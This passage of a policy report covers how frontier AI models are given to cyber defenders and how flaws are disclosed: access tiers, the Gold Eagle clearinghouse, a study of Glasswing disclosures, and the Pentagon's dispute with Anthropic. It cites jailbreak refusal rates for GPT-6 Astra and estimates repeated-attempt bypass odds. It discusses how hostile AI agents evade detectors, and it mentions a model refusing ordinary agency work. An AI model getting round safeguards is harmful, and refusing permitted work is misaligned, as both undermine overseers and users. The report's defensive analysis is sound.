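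Choosing members by how many people depend on them makes sense, because one repair then protects millions of users. But Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, and it cannot select that many by hand. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

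| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

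All three tiers use the same models and differ in how much the safeguards block. Most companies that run critical infrastructure are supposed to use the lowest tier.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has mostly released its models to the public with dangerous abilities blocked, then removed some blocks for people it has vetted. In August it gave vetted defenders in its Daybreak programme GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer requests. Many defenders had run into high refusal rates on the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The new model belongs to the Daybreak Red tier, for people who look for flaws and test exploits, as Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* explains.

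OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra because of the model's "Critical" rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers at first. Another tier, Daybreak Blue, would come next. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them.

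This approach gives defenders more access while letting ordinary customers use a new model for other work, but it depends on the blocks working. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, and the model refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would get past the model's own refusals at least once about 36% of the time. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also runs separate programs that watch for misuse and puts tighter limits on suspicious accounts. These safeguards also block some legitimate work, and OpenAI expected them to be more disruptive at launch than it ultimately wanted.

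Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This means OpenAI is deciding whether to trust many defenders that it also wants as customers. That is a good reason to publish the rules for admission, as Anthropic did in October, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI chooses badly.

### Choosing partners with the government

Under Executive Order 14409, developers who join the voluntary scheme choose their "trusted partners" together with the government. Mondaq notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing them. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks wrote that the scheme was meant for models that make large jumps in cyber ability, not every new version.

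Government officials could improve a developer's choice of which defenders get early access. They know which private companies the military and other essential services depend on, and they can check whether an applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service. A developer choosing alone might also favour its best customers.

Officials could favour their friends or punish their critics. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the provision could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic had already been in such a conflict. Shortly before it announced Mythos Preview, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Other agencies, including the NSA, kept working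 with Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Those agencies clearly still found the company useful, so a dispute with one department does not necessarily mean the government should distrust a company.

According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, companies badly want to be trusted partners, but the scheme has caused much confusion outside the administration. The framework behind it was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allies could lose the early access they now get directly from the companies.

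Publishing the criteria for early access would remove much of the problem without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Three obvious criteria are how many people depend on the applicant's software, whether the applicant can fix the flaws it finds, and whether it can protect the model from theft. An organisation that the government turned down could then use the published criteria to appeal.

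### What early access did for the first members

The best evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which uses public records rather than Anthropic's totals. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, collected all 176,384 flaws that received a CVE number and became public between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 from China's national database. He then matched them to the companies whose products they affected, the people who found them, where known, and reports of attacks.

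He studied the twelve launch members of Glasswing and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, none of which could have joined later because Anthropic does not let Chinese-controlled companies use its models. He also used 26 large firms from elsewhere, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, but only up to May, since some may have gained access in June. A further check added a few Russian firms.

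The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed:

effect = change at Glasswing firms − change at Chinese firms

The comparison cancels out anything that raised disclosures by the same percentage in both groups. Mosk measured the changes in logarithms, and the difference for all flaws was 0.784. This means Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than if they had followed the Chinese trend (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). Before the launch, an average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month, so this comes to about 36 more a month.

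| Outcome | Change after access |
|---|---|
| All flaws disclosed | About 36 more per firm each month (120%) |
| High-impact flaws, meaning those with above-median potential damage | About 23 more per firm each month (150%) |
| Flaws that attackers could use remotely without a login | About 110% more |
| Time makers took to fix reported flaws | No slower |
| Reports on Glasswing firms' code by researchers who had worked only on it | 57% fewer |
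| The same researchers' reports on code from other non-Chinese firms | About 2.4 times as many |

The extra flaws were not just a backlog of old reports, which would have had long waits between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw. The median wait fell from 75 days to 22. Mosk found no effect when he repeated the analysis with a launch date one year earlier, and no single firm accounts for the result.

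The size of the effect is less certain. Many of the Chinese flaws are in home routers from Tenda and TOTOLINK, which are not much like Microsoft. Compared with the 26 large firms that Mosk counts as lacking early access, the increase was only about 40%, though that comparison covers just the first two months. The 40% figure may also be too low, because Mosk includes Cloudflare among the 26, while Anthropic describes it using Mythos Preview by May.

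People without the model also found many of the new flaws. At the average Glasswing firm, flaws credited to its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, and flaws reported by outsiders rose from 18 to 54. Some of those outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but most were new names, and many were individuals who could use only public AI tools. Public models were probably good enough by then to raise disclosures on their own. Mosk tried to account for this by separating out the period after February, when Claude Opus 4.6 became available, which lowered the estimated effect of Mythos Preview to about 63%. That adjustment may go too far, because Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

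Mosk tested whether fixing slowed down by looking at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to Glasswing firms and others. The Initiative passes researchers' findings to software makers. The Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix the flaws, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Makers of Linux systems also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day. But he could measure only flaws that had been fixed and published. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic and all its partners found over 10,000 serious ones in the first weeks. Thousands may have been waiting to be fixed or published, and no public record covers them.

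Companies pay outside researchers rewards for reporting flaws, and AI could have put these researchers out of work. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had found flaws in 2024. Those who had concentrated on Glasswing firms' code moved to other companies' code and were no more likely to stop altogether. This gave the other companies some free benefit from a model they could not use. The 57% shift amounts to only about one fewer report per person every two years, and some of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. Mosk did not measure what the researchers earned.

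### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

More disclosures could help attackers by giving them more flaws to use on machines that nobody has updated. Mosk found that, before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to Chinese firms, the share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, to about 0.5%. It would be easy to read this as a fall of two thirds in attacks, but suppose the firms went from 100 flaws to 250:

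- before: 1.4% of 100 = 1.4 exploited flaws
- after: 0.5% of 250 = 1.25 exploited flaws

The two results are nearly the same. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using.

The actual counts fit this explanation. The Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. So the extra disclosures did not lead to a large rise in attacks, but early access did not noticeably reduce them.

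The numbers are small, so the analysis could miss smaller changes. Mosk's standard errors imply that the number of flaws exploited within three months could have changed by anything from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. For attacks that started only after publication, the kind that extra disclosures might cause, the range runs from a fall of 78% to nearly three times as many. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive, not established.

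The share of newly public flaws that attackers were already using, known as zero-days, fell by about 70%, while the number of zero-days stayed at about four a month. The fall in share is largely what one would expect from searching code, so it may not show that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. Models reading code usually find flaws that nobody is using, whereas companies often learn of a zero-day by catching an attack. If early access does prevent zero-days, the benefit should appear later, because attackers had prepared most of those used in mid-2026 before the launch.

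The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. This gave attackers more material to work with, though they did not visibly use it within three months.

The study's most important limit is that Mosk observed when makers published fixes, not when customers such as hospitals and water companies installed them. He therefore measured how many flaws the makers dealt with, but not how safe their customers were. In October, for example, many PHP servers stayed vulnerable after the patch came out. The attackers in his study also had no model like Mythos Preview. Once attackers have one, they may exploit more of the published flaws, and do it faster.

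### Who gains and who is left out

Anthropic alone chose the first members. Organisations then spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A public selection process would have been fairer, but it could easily have used up much of the head start. Letting Anthropic choose was therefore reasonable in April, but it is harder to justify for a permanent scheme. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work. Anthropic's October rules let applicants see what they need to qualify, though the company can still withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

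All the named launch members have their headquarters in the United States, and most are very large. Their customers benefit wherever they live, because a repaired version of Windows or Chrome is as safe in Kenya as in California. This is a good reason to give early access to companies that make widely used software, but a weaker one for security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which may have gained an advantage over competitors that got the model later.

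Individual researchers could not use Mythos Preview at first. Since October they have been able to apply for Defense Access with identity documents, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. They still cannot apply for the tier that allows writing exploits, although a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw is serious. Smaller testing firms can apply if they have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers, and can show some evidence of their work. These rules shut out some capable people, but a criminal can easily claim to be an independent researcher.

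A small operator, such as a water company, rarely writes its own software, so a model that finds flaws in code would give it a list of problems that only its suppliers can fix. It would gain more from having a security company use the model on its behalf. Anthropic accepts applications for such services, in which the security company's staff run the model and customers see only the finished work. This doesn't settle who pays for the service.

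Differences in access between countries are the hardest to justify to those left out. Mosk compares Anthropic's ban on Chinese and Russian companies to an export control, because it gives firms in some countries a way to secure their products that firms in others lack. The ban also affects people outside those countries, because Chinese routers and cameras are used around the world. Criminals take over large numbers of these devices to build networks for further attacks, so an unfixed flaw in a Chinese router can endanger an American hospital.

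Giving the model to the router's maker would be risky, however. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, so the government could learn of them before foreign users had a patch. The government could also pressure a company to share the model itself. It would be safer for researchers elsewhere to examine these devices with the model and report any flaws they find to the makers. Mosk saw some outside researchers move to Chinese products after the launch, but too few for a reliable estimate. Paying more of them to do so would protect foreign users without giving any Chinese company the model, provided the makers issue patches and the routers' owners install them.

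## Sharing information about flaws and attacks

Defenders who use an early model to find a flaw have to tell the people who can fix it without telling attackers. The 2026 plans usually discuss information about flaws under "information sharing", along with two other kinds of information that need quite different handling.

| | Reports of flaws | Intelligence about attackers | Developers' knowledge of misuse |
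|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A mistake in how PHP handles errors | The internet addresses and methods used in a break-in | An account that uses a model to attack companies |
| Who has it | The finder and the software's maker | Victims, security companies, intelligence agencies | AI companies |
| Who needs it | The maker, then everyone who runs the software | Likely next victims | Other AI companies, cloud companies, investigators |
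| What stays secret | The flaw, until a fix is ready | How the intelligence was obtained | Customers' data and the methods of detection |

A report of an unfixed flaw should reach very few people, because any of them could misuse it. Intelligence about attackers should usually go to many people quickly, since attackers can change their internet addresses in minutes. AI companies' knowledge of misuse is the hardest to share, because much of it comes from customers' private conversations and because explaining how a company caught one attacker teaches others what to avoid. Anthropic has promised federal officials early access to its threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

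People who share sensitive security information often label it with the Traffic Light Protocol. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains the four labels: red is for named recipients only, amber for an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, green for a trusted community, and clear for anyone.

### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline, and said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports. The Treasury works on it with CISA and the Department of War. Companies choose whether to take part, and Gold Eagle does not order anyone to fix a flaw.

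ExecutiveGov (2026) reported CISA's description of the early steps, and officials described the later ones in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Together they give this sequence:

1. **Intake.** A company or researcher submits findings, often a large batch from an AI model.
2. **Removal of duplicates.** Gold Eagle's software groups reports of the same flaw.
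3. **Validation.** Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real.
4. **A case.** A report that meets CISA's rules for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, a website where finders, makers and coordinators can work on a flaw in private. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs it.
5. **Ranking.** Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws are most urgent.
6. **Patch.** The engineers help to fix the flaw, and Gold Eagle passes the result to the organisations that need it. In July, officials were still building a way to do this without leaks.

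Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) describes a different order from CISA's, in which people report to VINCE, anonymously if they wish, and VINCE passes the reports to Gold Eagle. CISA's description is probably more reliable because CISA helps run the system, but CISA still tells people with ordinary reports to go straight to VINCE.

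Removing duplicates could save maintainers a lot of time. If ten companies run the same model on the same open-source library, its maintainer could get ten differently worded reports of one flaw. Checking whether reported flaws are real may be less useful than it sounds. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about false reports are "probably a bit outdated". Anthropic's figures from May partly support him, because most of the flaws reviewers checked were real. But many were less serious than the model had rated them, so maintainers still need help ranking flaws by severity.

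A ranking can also go out of date as models improve. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official in charge of vulnerability management, said in October that most flaws "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He added that his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which let an attacker disrupt a service, into one that allowed remote code execution. PHP's developers had also put off fixing a flaw that did not look urgent. Gold Eagle should therefore recheck its low-ranked flaws whenever a much stronger model appears.

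Officials have said very little about results. Gazlay said Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, but neither he nor the launch statement gave the number of flaws it had received, confirmed or helped to fix. Spending one hour on each of 200,000 cases would occupy about 110 people full-time for a year. If software could safely set aside nine cases in ten, 11 people would be enough. The system's value therefore depends heavily on how well the software sorts reports, and officials have published no data on that.

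Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should establish a baseline now, or nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped. Two useful measures would be the time from report to patch and the share of reports that are duplicates. The government could publish both without revealing any flaw.

### Objections to Gold Eagle

Many experts dislike the Treasury's leading role. Moussouris says software makers and researchers have trusted CERT/CC, the coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, for decades and have working relationships with CISA, but that the Treasury has neither that trust nor those relationships. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this job. The Treasury does know the large banks, which were among the first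 users of Mythos Preview, and CISA says it is helping to run Gold Eagle.

For open-source maintainers, which agency leads probably matters less than who handles the case. CERT/CC staff do that work, and Moussouris says the center lacks the money for enough analysts. Reports could then wait weeks or months. The June order provided no new money, so the next available funds would be better spent on more analysts than on another sorting tool.

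Even a well-run clearinghouse does not add people to write and install fixes. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that security teams already had more repairs than they could complete before AI added more. Officials say that industry and government engineers will help, but they have not said how many. The shortage of people is the most serious objection, because open-source maintainers were already struggling to keep up with Anthropic's reports in May.

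Users sometimes write their own patches for old software that its maker no longer supports, and Cybersecurity Dive suggests that Gold Eagle could tell others about these patches. That would have helped in October, when the oldest versions of PHP got no official repair. Someone would have to check the patches first, because an attacker could offer a malicious one.

IBM and Red Hat (Lightwell), the Linux Foundation (Akrites), and Chainguard (Athena) have started similar work. Stamos thinks these projects make Gold Eagle unnecessary. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. The government also knows more than any company about which targets foreign intelligence services are after. It would be sensible for Gold Eagle to leave most searching to private groups and concentrate on warnings and ranking.

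A large collection of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target. Moussouris asks why an attacker would hack more than a thousand software projects and companies when one database holds all their flaws. Gold Eagle could limit the damage from a break-in by leaving working exploits with the flaw's finder and the software's maker, and storing only enough detail to recognise duplicates and rank the flaws.

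### Liability for sharing

A company that reports an unfixed flaw in its own product creates a record that a regulator or an angry customer might want to see. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the federal immigration agency USCIS, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies have little information about what protection they would get. He wants Congress to add protections for companies that report their own flaws.

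The main existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It limits companies' liability for sharing information about threats and defences, exempts that information from freedom-of-information requests, and preserves legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. It also protects competitors who work together on security from antitrust claims, though Mondaq advises companies to check whether their work with Gold Eagle qualifies. The law protects companies for sharing information, so a customer whose data criminals stole through a flaw could presumably still sue over the flaw.

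Congress let the law lapse during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. It then extended the law to 30 September, and later to 11 December. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). In late November the law was still due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

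Predictions of what would happen if the law expired vary widely. A White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that private companies' exchange of threat information might collapse. Yet the law's lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law, so the lapse is weak evidence of what a permanent expiry would do. Contracts could replace some of the law's protection, but they could not stop a customer who never signed one from suing.

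The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that Section 1706 of the bill would also define AI in the law and require the government to stay able to share threat information in real time. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. A long renewal is worth passing even if the warnings are exaggerated, because lawyers cannot easily approve a permanent sharing arrangement under a law that expires every few months.

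### Why AI strains coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure works best if nobody else finds the flaw while its maker prepares a fix. Suppose that other people find a flaw independently at an average rate of r times a month. The chance that at least one of them finds it within t months is

1 − e^(−rt)

If someone else would find an obscure flaw once every 50 months on average, r is 0.02, and keeping the flaw secret for a year carries a 21% risk that somebody else finds it. If AI raises the rate to once every two months, r is 0.5. The risk over a year is then almost 100%, and even two weeks of secrecy carries a 22% risk. These rates are invented, and many of the other finders would be honest, but the example shows how a secrecy period that once made sense can become far too long.

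There is good evidence that more people are finding flaws. In Mosk's data, the number of flaws that outsiders reported to Project Glasswing's launch members tripled after the launch. According to the newsletter inbitcoinwetrust, 16 volunteers ran AI models over 390 Bitcoin-related software projects in late July and found 4,962 possible flaws in 27.5 hours, 85 of which the models rated critical. People had not confirmed most of the findings, so the total mainly shows how much checking one day's search can create.

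Keeping a flaw secret until a fix exists gives the software's maker time to write one. If the flaw were published earlier, users could do little except take the software offline. Once the fix is released, secrecy about the flaw protects people who have not updated yet. AI weakens secrecy more after the release than before it, because it makes working backwards from a patch to the flaw much faster.

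### The PHP flaws

PHP's maintainers needed time to prepare a fix. Calif, a Californian security company working with OpenAI, began checking PHP on 30 July at the PHP Foundation's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 11 August, a Calif researcher and OpenAI's own researchers both found ways to exploit a flaw that the foundation had known about since 2024. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, later found a related flaw independently. OpenAI's announcement emphasised its model, but WIRED reported that Calif also relied on human expertise.

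The repair took about ten weeks because it required major changes to PHP's engine. Publishing the details in August would have left most websites defenceless. Secrecy was useful in this case, although Tom's Hardware called the usual 90 days of it pointless now that AI can search for flaws so quickly. The first known attack attempt, which Amazon's decoy servers recorded on 17 October, came 67 days after Calif's discovery. But a second team found the same way in on the same day as Calif, so the maintainers were also lucky that no attacker found it sooner.

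Details leaked on 20 October, so the maintainers released the patches on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. Hackaday reports that a batch of Linux kernel flaws also became public early that week because someone sent them to a public mailing list instead of the private one. Such leaks predate today's AI models. In 2018, the six-month secrecy period for Meltdown and Spectre, two serious flaws in computer processors, ended six days early.

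A flaw is more likely to leak when more people know about it. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the risk is about 10% with 10 organisations and 39% with 50. The maintainers could reduce this risk by first telling the people writing the fix, and waiting until shortly before release to tell companies that can block attacks. Cloudflare turned on protection for its customers, including non-paying ones, about nine hours before the public announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. This was a good use of advance notice because it protected many sites whose owners had not yet heard of the flaw.

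Attackers made many attempts, but it is unclear how much damage they did. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes, and later millions. Amazon described the flaw as "broadly exploited", but the PHP Foundation told WIRED it had seen no successful attack by 24 October. At the end of the month, Hackaday wrote that researchers were still struggling to demonstrate a complete attack under realistic conditions. Amazon may have been counting attempts, and victims may not have noticed successful intrusions yet.

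OpenAI wants its procedure for PHP to become a standard for critical flaws found by AI, according to the Russian-language article *В PHP устранили критическую уязвимость, найденную ИИ-моделями* (2026). The procedure brought together the maintainers, security companies, CISA and the White House. It is a good basis for handling flaws this widespread, but a standard would also need a plan for leaks. The maintainers could agree in advance on who decides whether to release early, which temporary protections go out first, and what users should do if the patch is not ready. Akamai advised other security companies to protect customers first and publish blog posts only after the official notice.

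### Bitcoin Core's shorter secrecy periods

Bitcoin Core is the main software for running the Bitcoin network. Nobody can force its users to update, and many wait months to make sure that a new version works. Its developers therefore used to keep some flaws secret long after fixing them. They changed the policy on 22 October 2026, according to inbitcoinwetrust's account:

| Type of flaw | Old policy | New policy |
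|---|---|---|
| Low severity | Publish two weeks after the next major version | The same, unless the flaw is easy to find |
| Medium or high severity, hard to find | Publish two weeks after support ends for the last affected version, often about a year | The same |
| Medium or high severity, easy to find | The same long wait | Fix all supported versions and publish a notice at once |
| Critical | Decide case by case | The same |

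Under the old policy, careful users who ran a supported version could remain vulnerable for months without knowing. To avoid alerting attackers, the developers often put a fix quietly into the next major version and did not release it for older versions they still supported. Antoine Poinsot, who wrote the new policy, explained that AI had made it much easier to find some kinds of flaw and to spot hidden fixes. He concluded that secrecy about easy-to-find flaws "achieves little" and delays the repair.

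This change is narrower than the newsletter suggests by presenting it as the end of an era. Developers still receive reports privately and prepare a fix before they publish. The only change is that they no longer stay silent for long afterwards about flaws that a model can easily find. This seems right, because an attacker with the same model would probably find such a flaw anyway, and users need to know that an update is urgent.

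Deciding what counts as easy to find will be harder. The developers could give several public models the relevant code with a simple request and count how many find the flaw. Each test would cost little, but they would have to repeat it for every secret flaw when a better model comes out, because a flaw that qualifies for a year of secrecy in October could be easy to find by spring.

Developers may have little time to fix a flaw after it is reported privately. The volunteers who ran the July search privately reported a flaw in BTCPay Server, software that lets shops accept Bitcoin. According to the newsletter, attackers found the same flaw independently within days and stole money from shops. Their independence is hard to prove because the report might have leaked, but either explanation is a reason to fix such flaws quickly.

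### The intelligence director's office as a federal hub

A company that discovers a foreign spy using its AI model could reasonably report it to the FBI, CISA, the NSA or CAISI. One proposal would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, the central place for such information. Its staff could compare a developer's report of a suspicious account with intercepted messages and earlier attacks. No company could make that comparison, and a single agency might have only some of the information needed.

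The office is well suited to receive developers' reports of misuse and intelligence about attackers, but not reports of unfixed flaws. Foreign software makers and volunteer maintainers would worry that an intelligence agency might keep a flaw for its own use, so CISA and CERT/CC should continue to handle those reports. CISA is also better placed to warn utilities and hospitals because it already works with them. After attacks on water systems in several states in July, an industry group stressed that shared information lets CISA and the FBI warn other possible victims.

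In November, the Director of National Intelligence was also standing in as National Cyber Director. That may have brought the two offices closer together, but the arrangement was due to end when the Senate confirmed a successor. A permanent hub would need its own staff and a deadline for passing on warnings.

Warnings at several levels of classification would let the hub share more. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from a spy that a foreign group plans to attack a certain make of water pump controller. Each version of the warning would contain only what its readers need:

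- **Top secret:** the source, the group and the full plan, for a few intelligence officials.
- **Secret:** the group's methods and likely targets, for security staff at large companies who have clearances.
- **Unclassified:** the controller's model number, the setting to change and the deadline, for every water company.

The water company can protect itself without knowing about the spy. But officials may write the classified versions first and then take weeks to approve the unclassified one, or remove so much from it that it is no longer useful. They should write the unclassified version first and send it within hours. AI developers may need the classified versions too, because details of a group's methods could help them recognise its accounts. Each large developer should therefore have a few staff with security clearances.

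### An exchange for detecting hostile AI agents

When an attacker uses an AI agent, the evidence is spread across several companies. The model's developer sees the attacker's requests, the cloud company sees the rented computers and the traffic leaving them, and the victim sees the break-in. An exchange would let these companies compare technical signs of an attack, such as internet addresses, payment details and unusual patterns of requests, without handing over whole conversations.

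Combining evidence matters because hostile agents are probably rare. Suppose that 100 of a million agent sessions in a day are hostile, and a developer's detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 hostile sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. If the cloud company then checked the flagged sessions with a separate detector that also caught 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, 81 hostile sessions and about 10 harmless ones would remain. About 89% of the remaining alarms would be correct, which is accurate enough for staff to investigate each one.

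The improvement depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. A security tester with permission to attack a client would look hostile to both companies, so the exchange would need a way to confirm who is authorised. Anthropic and OpenAI already vet such testers for their own programmes. The companies would also need an appeals process, because a mistaken report could cut an innocent customer off from several services at once.

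An attacker can avoid the developer's detector by downloading an open-weight model, but if they rent computers to run it, the cloud company could still notice the attack. The multi-agent operation that Google found in November ran from a server, where traffic could show one machine probing many unrelated websites. Attackers who own their computers or rent them from an uncooperative company would avoid this detection too, and only their victims could report them.

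Antitrust protection would be important for an exchange between competitors, which is another reason to renew the 2015 law. Congress should also settle whether the law covers information taken from conversations with a model, since legislators were not thinking of AI agents in 2015. The companies could start with addresses and malicious files, which security companies have exchanged for years, and leave out customers' conversations until the rules are clear.

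## What governments buy, and on what terms

Governments buy AI models for their own use, and they buy huge amounts of ordinary software that such models can attack. An agency that wants a model has to work out how to get a capable one quickly and keep it running. When it buys ordinary software, it can use its size as a customer to make suppliers sell safer products, which their other customers then get too.

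### How agencies get AI models

US agencies normally cannot use a cloud service until it passes a security review under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). In May 2026, according to MeriTalk, a White House budget official said federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia was trying to speed frontier models through this process.

The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company could support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That clearance covered the company and did not have to be repeated for every model. An agency that waited 18 months for each new model would be using weaker tools than attackers could download, because open-weight models recently trailed closed ones on hacking by 4 to 7 months. The sensible way to go faster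 is to review the company and its cloud service once, then give each new model a short test.

FedRAMP checks how a service protects data, so passing it does not show whether the model will perform the tasks an agency needs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners worked out a solution. An agency that wants a model for security work should try it on real tasks before signing a contract.

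In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The agreements open the way to using the companies' technology on classified networks up to top secret, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. They cover "other relevant capabilities" as well as models, so the Pentagon probably has fewer than eight interchangeable models to choose from.

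Another proposal would have the Department of Energy buy dedicated computing capacity and access to frontier models. The department is a natural buyer because its national laboratories already run supercomputers and handle secrets. But reserved capacity costs money even when nobody uses it. If a processor costs $3 an hour on demand and $2 an hour on a yearly contract, reserving the 192 processors used in the AgentFlow search would cost about $3.4 million a year, while renting them on demand would cost about $97,000 a week. The reservation would save money only if the laboratories used the processors for at least 35 weeks of the year.

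The better reason to reserve computing capacity is that everyone wants it at once in an emergency, which an event like October's PHP leak could cause. At other times, the laboratories could use it to test industrial controllers. Access to the models may be harder to arrange than access to the processors, because the department would need permission to run a closed model on its own machines and a right to that model's successors. Without that permission, it could run only open-weight models.

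An agency that relies on one supplier can lose its model overnight, as Anthropic's customers found in June. To reduce that risk, an agency can keep a second model approved and build its tools to work with both. This costs more, and if both models run on the same company's cloud, a failure there could still stop both.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The largest interruption so far resulted from the government's own decision. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200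 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include a similar clause in every AI contract it signed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

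Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

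Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies acted faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. None of these agencies had asked to use Claude for autonomous weapons.

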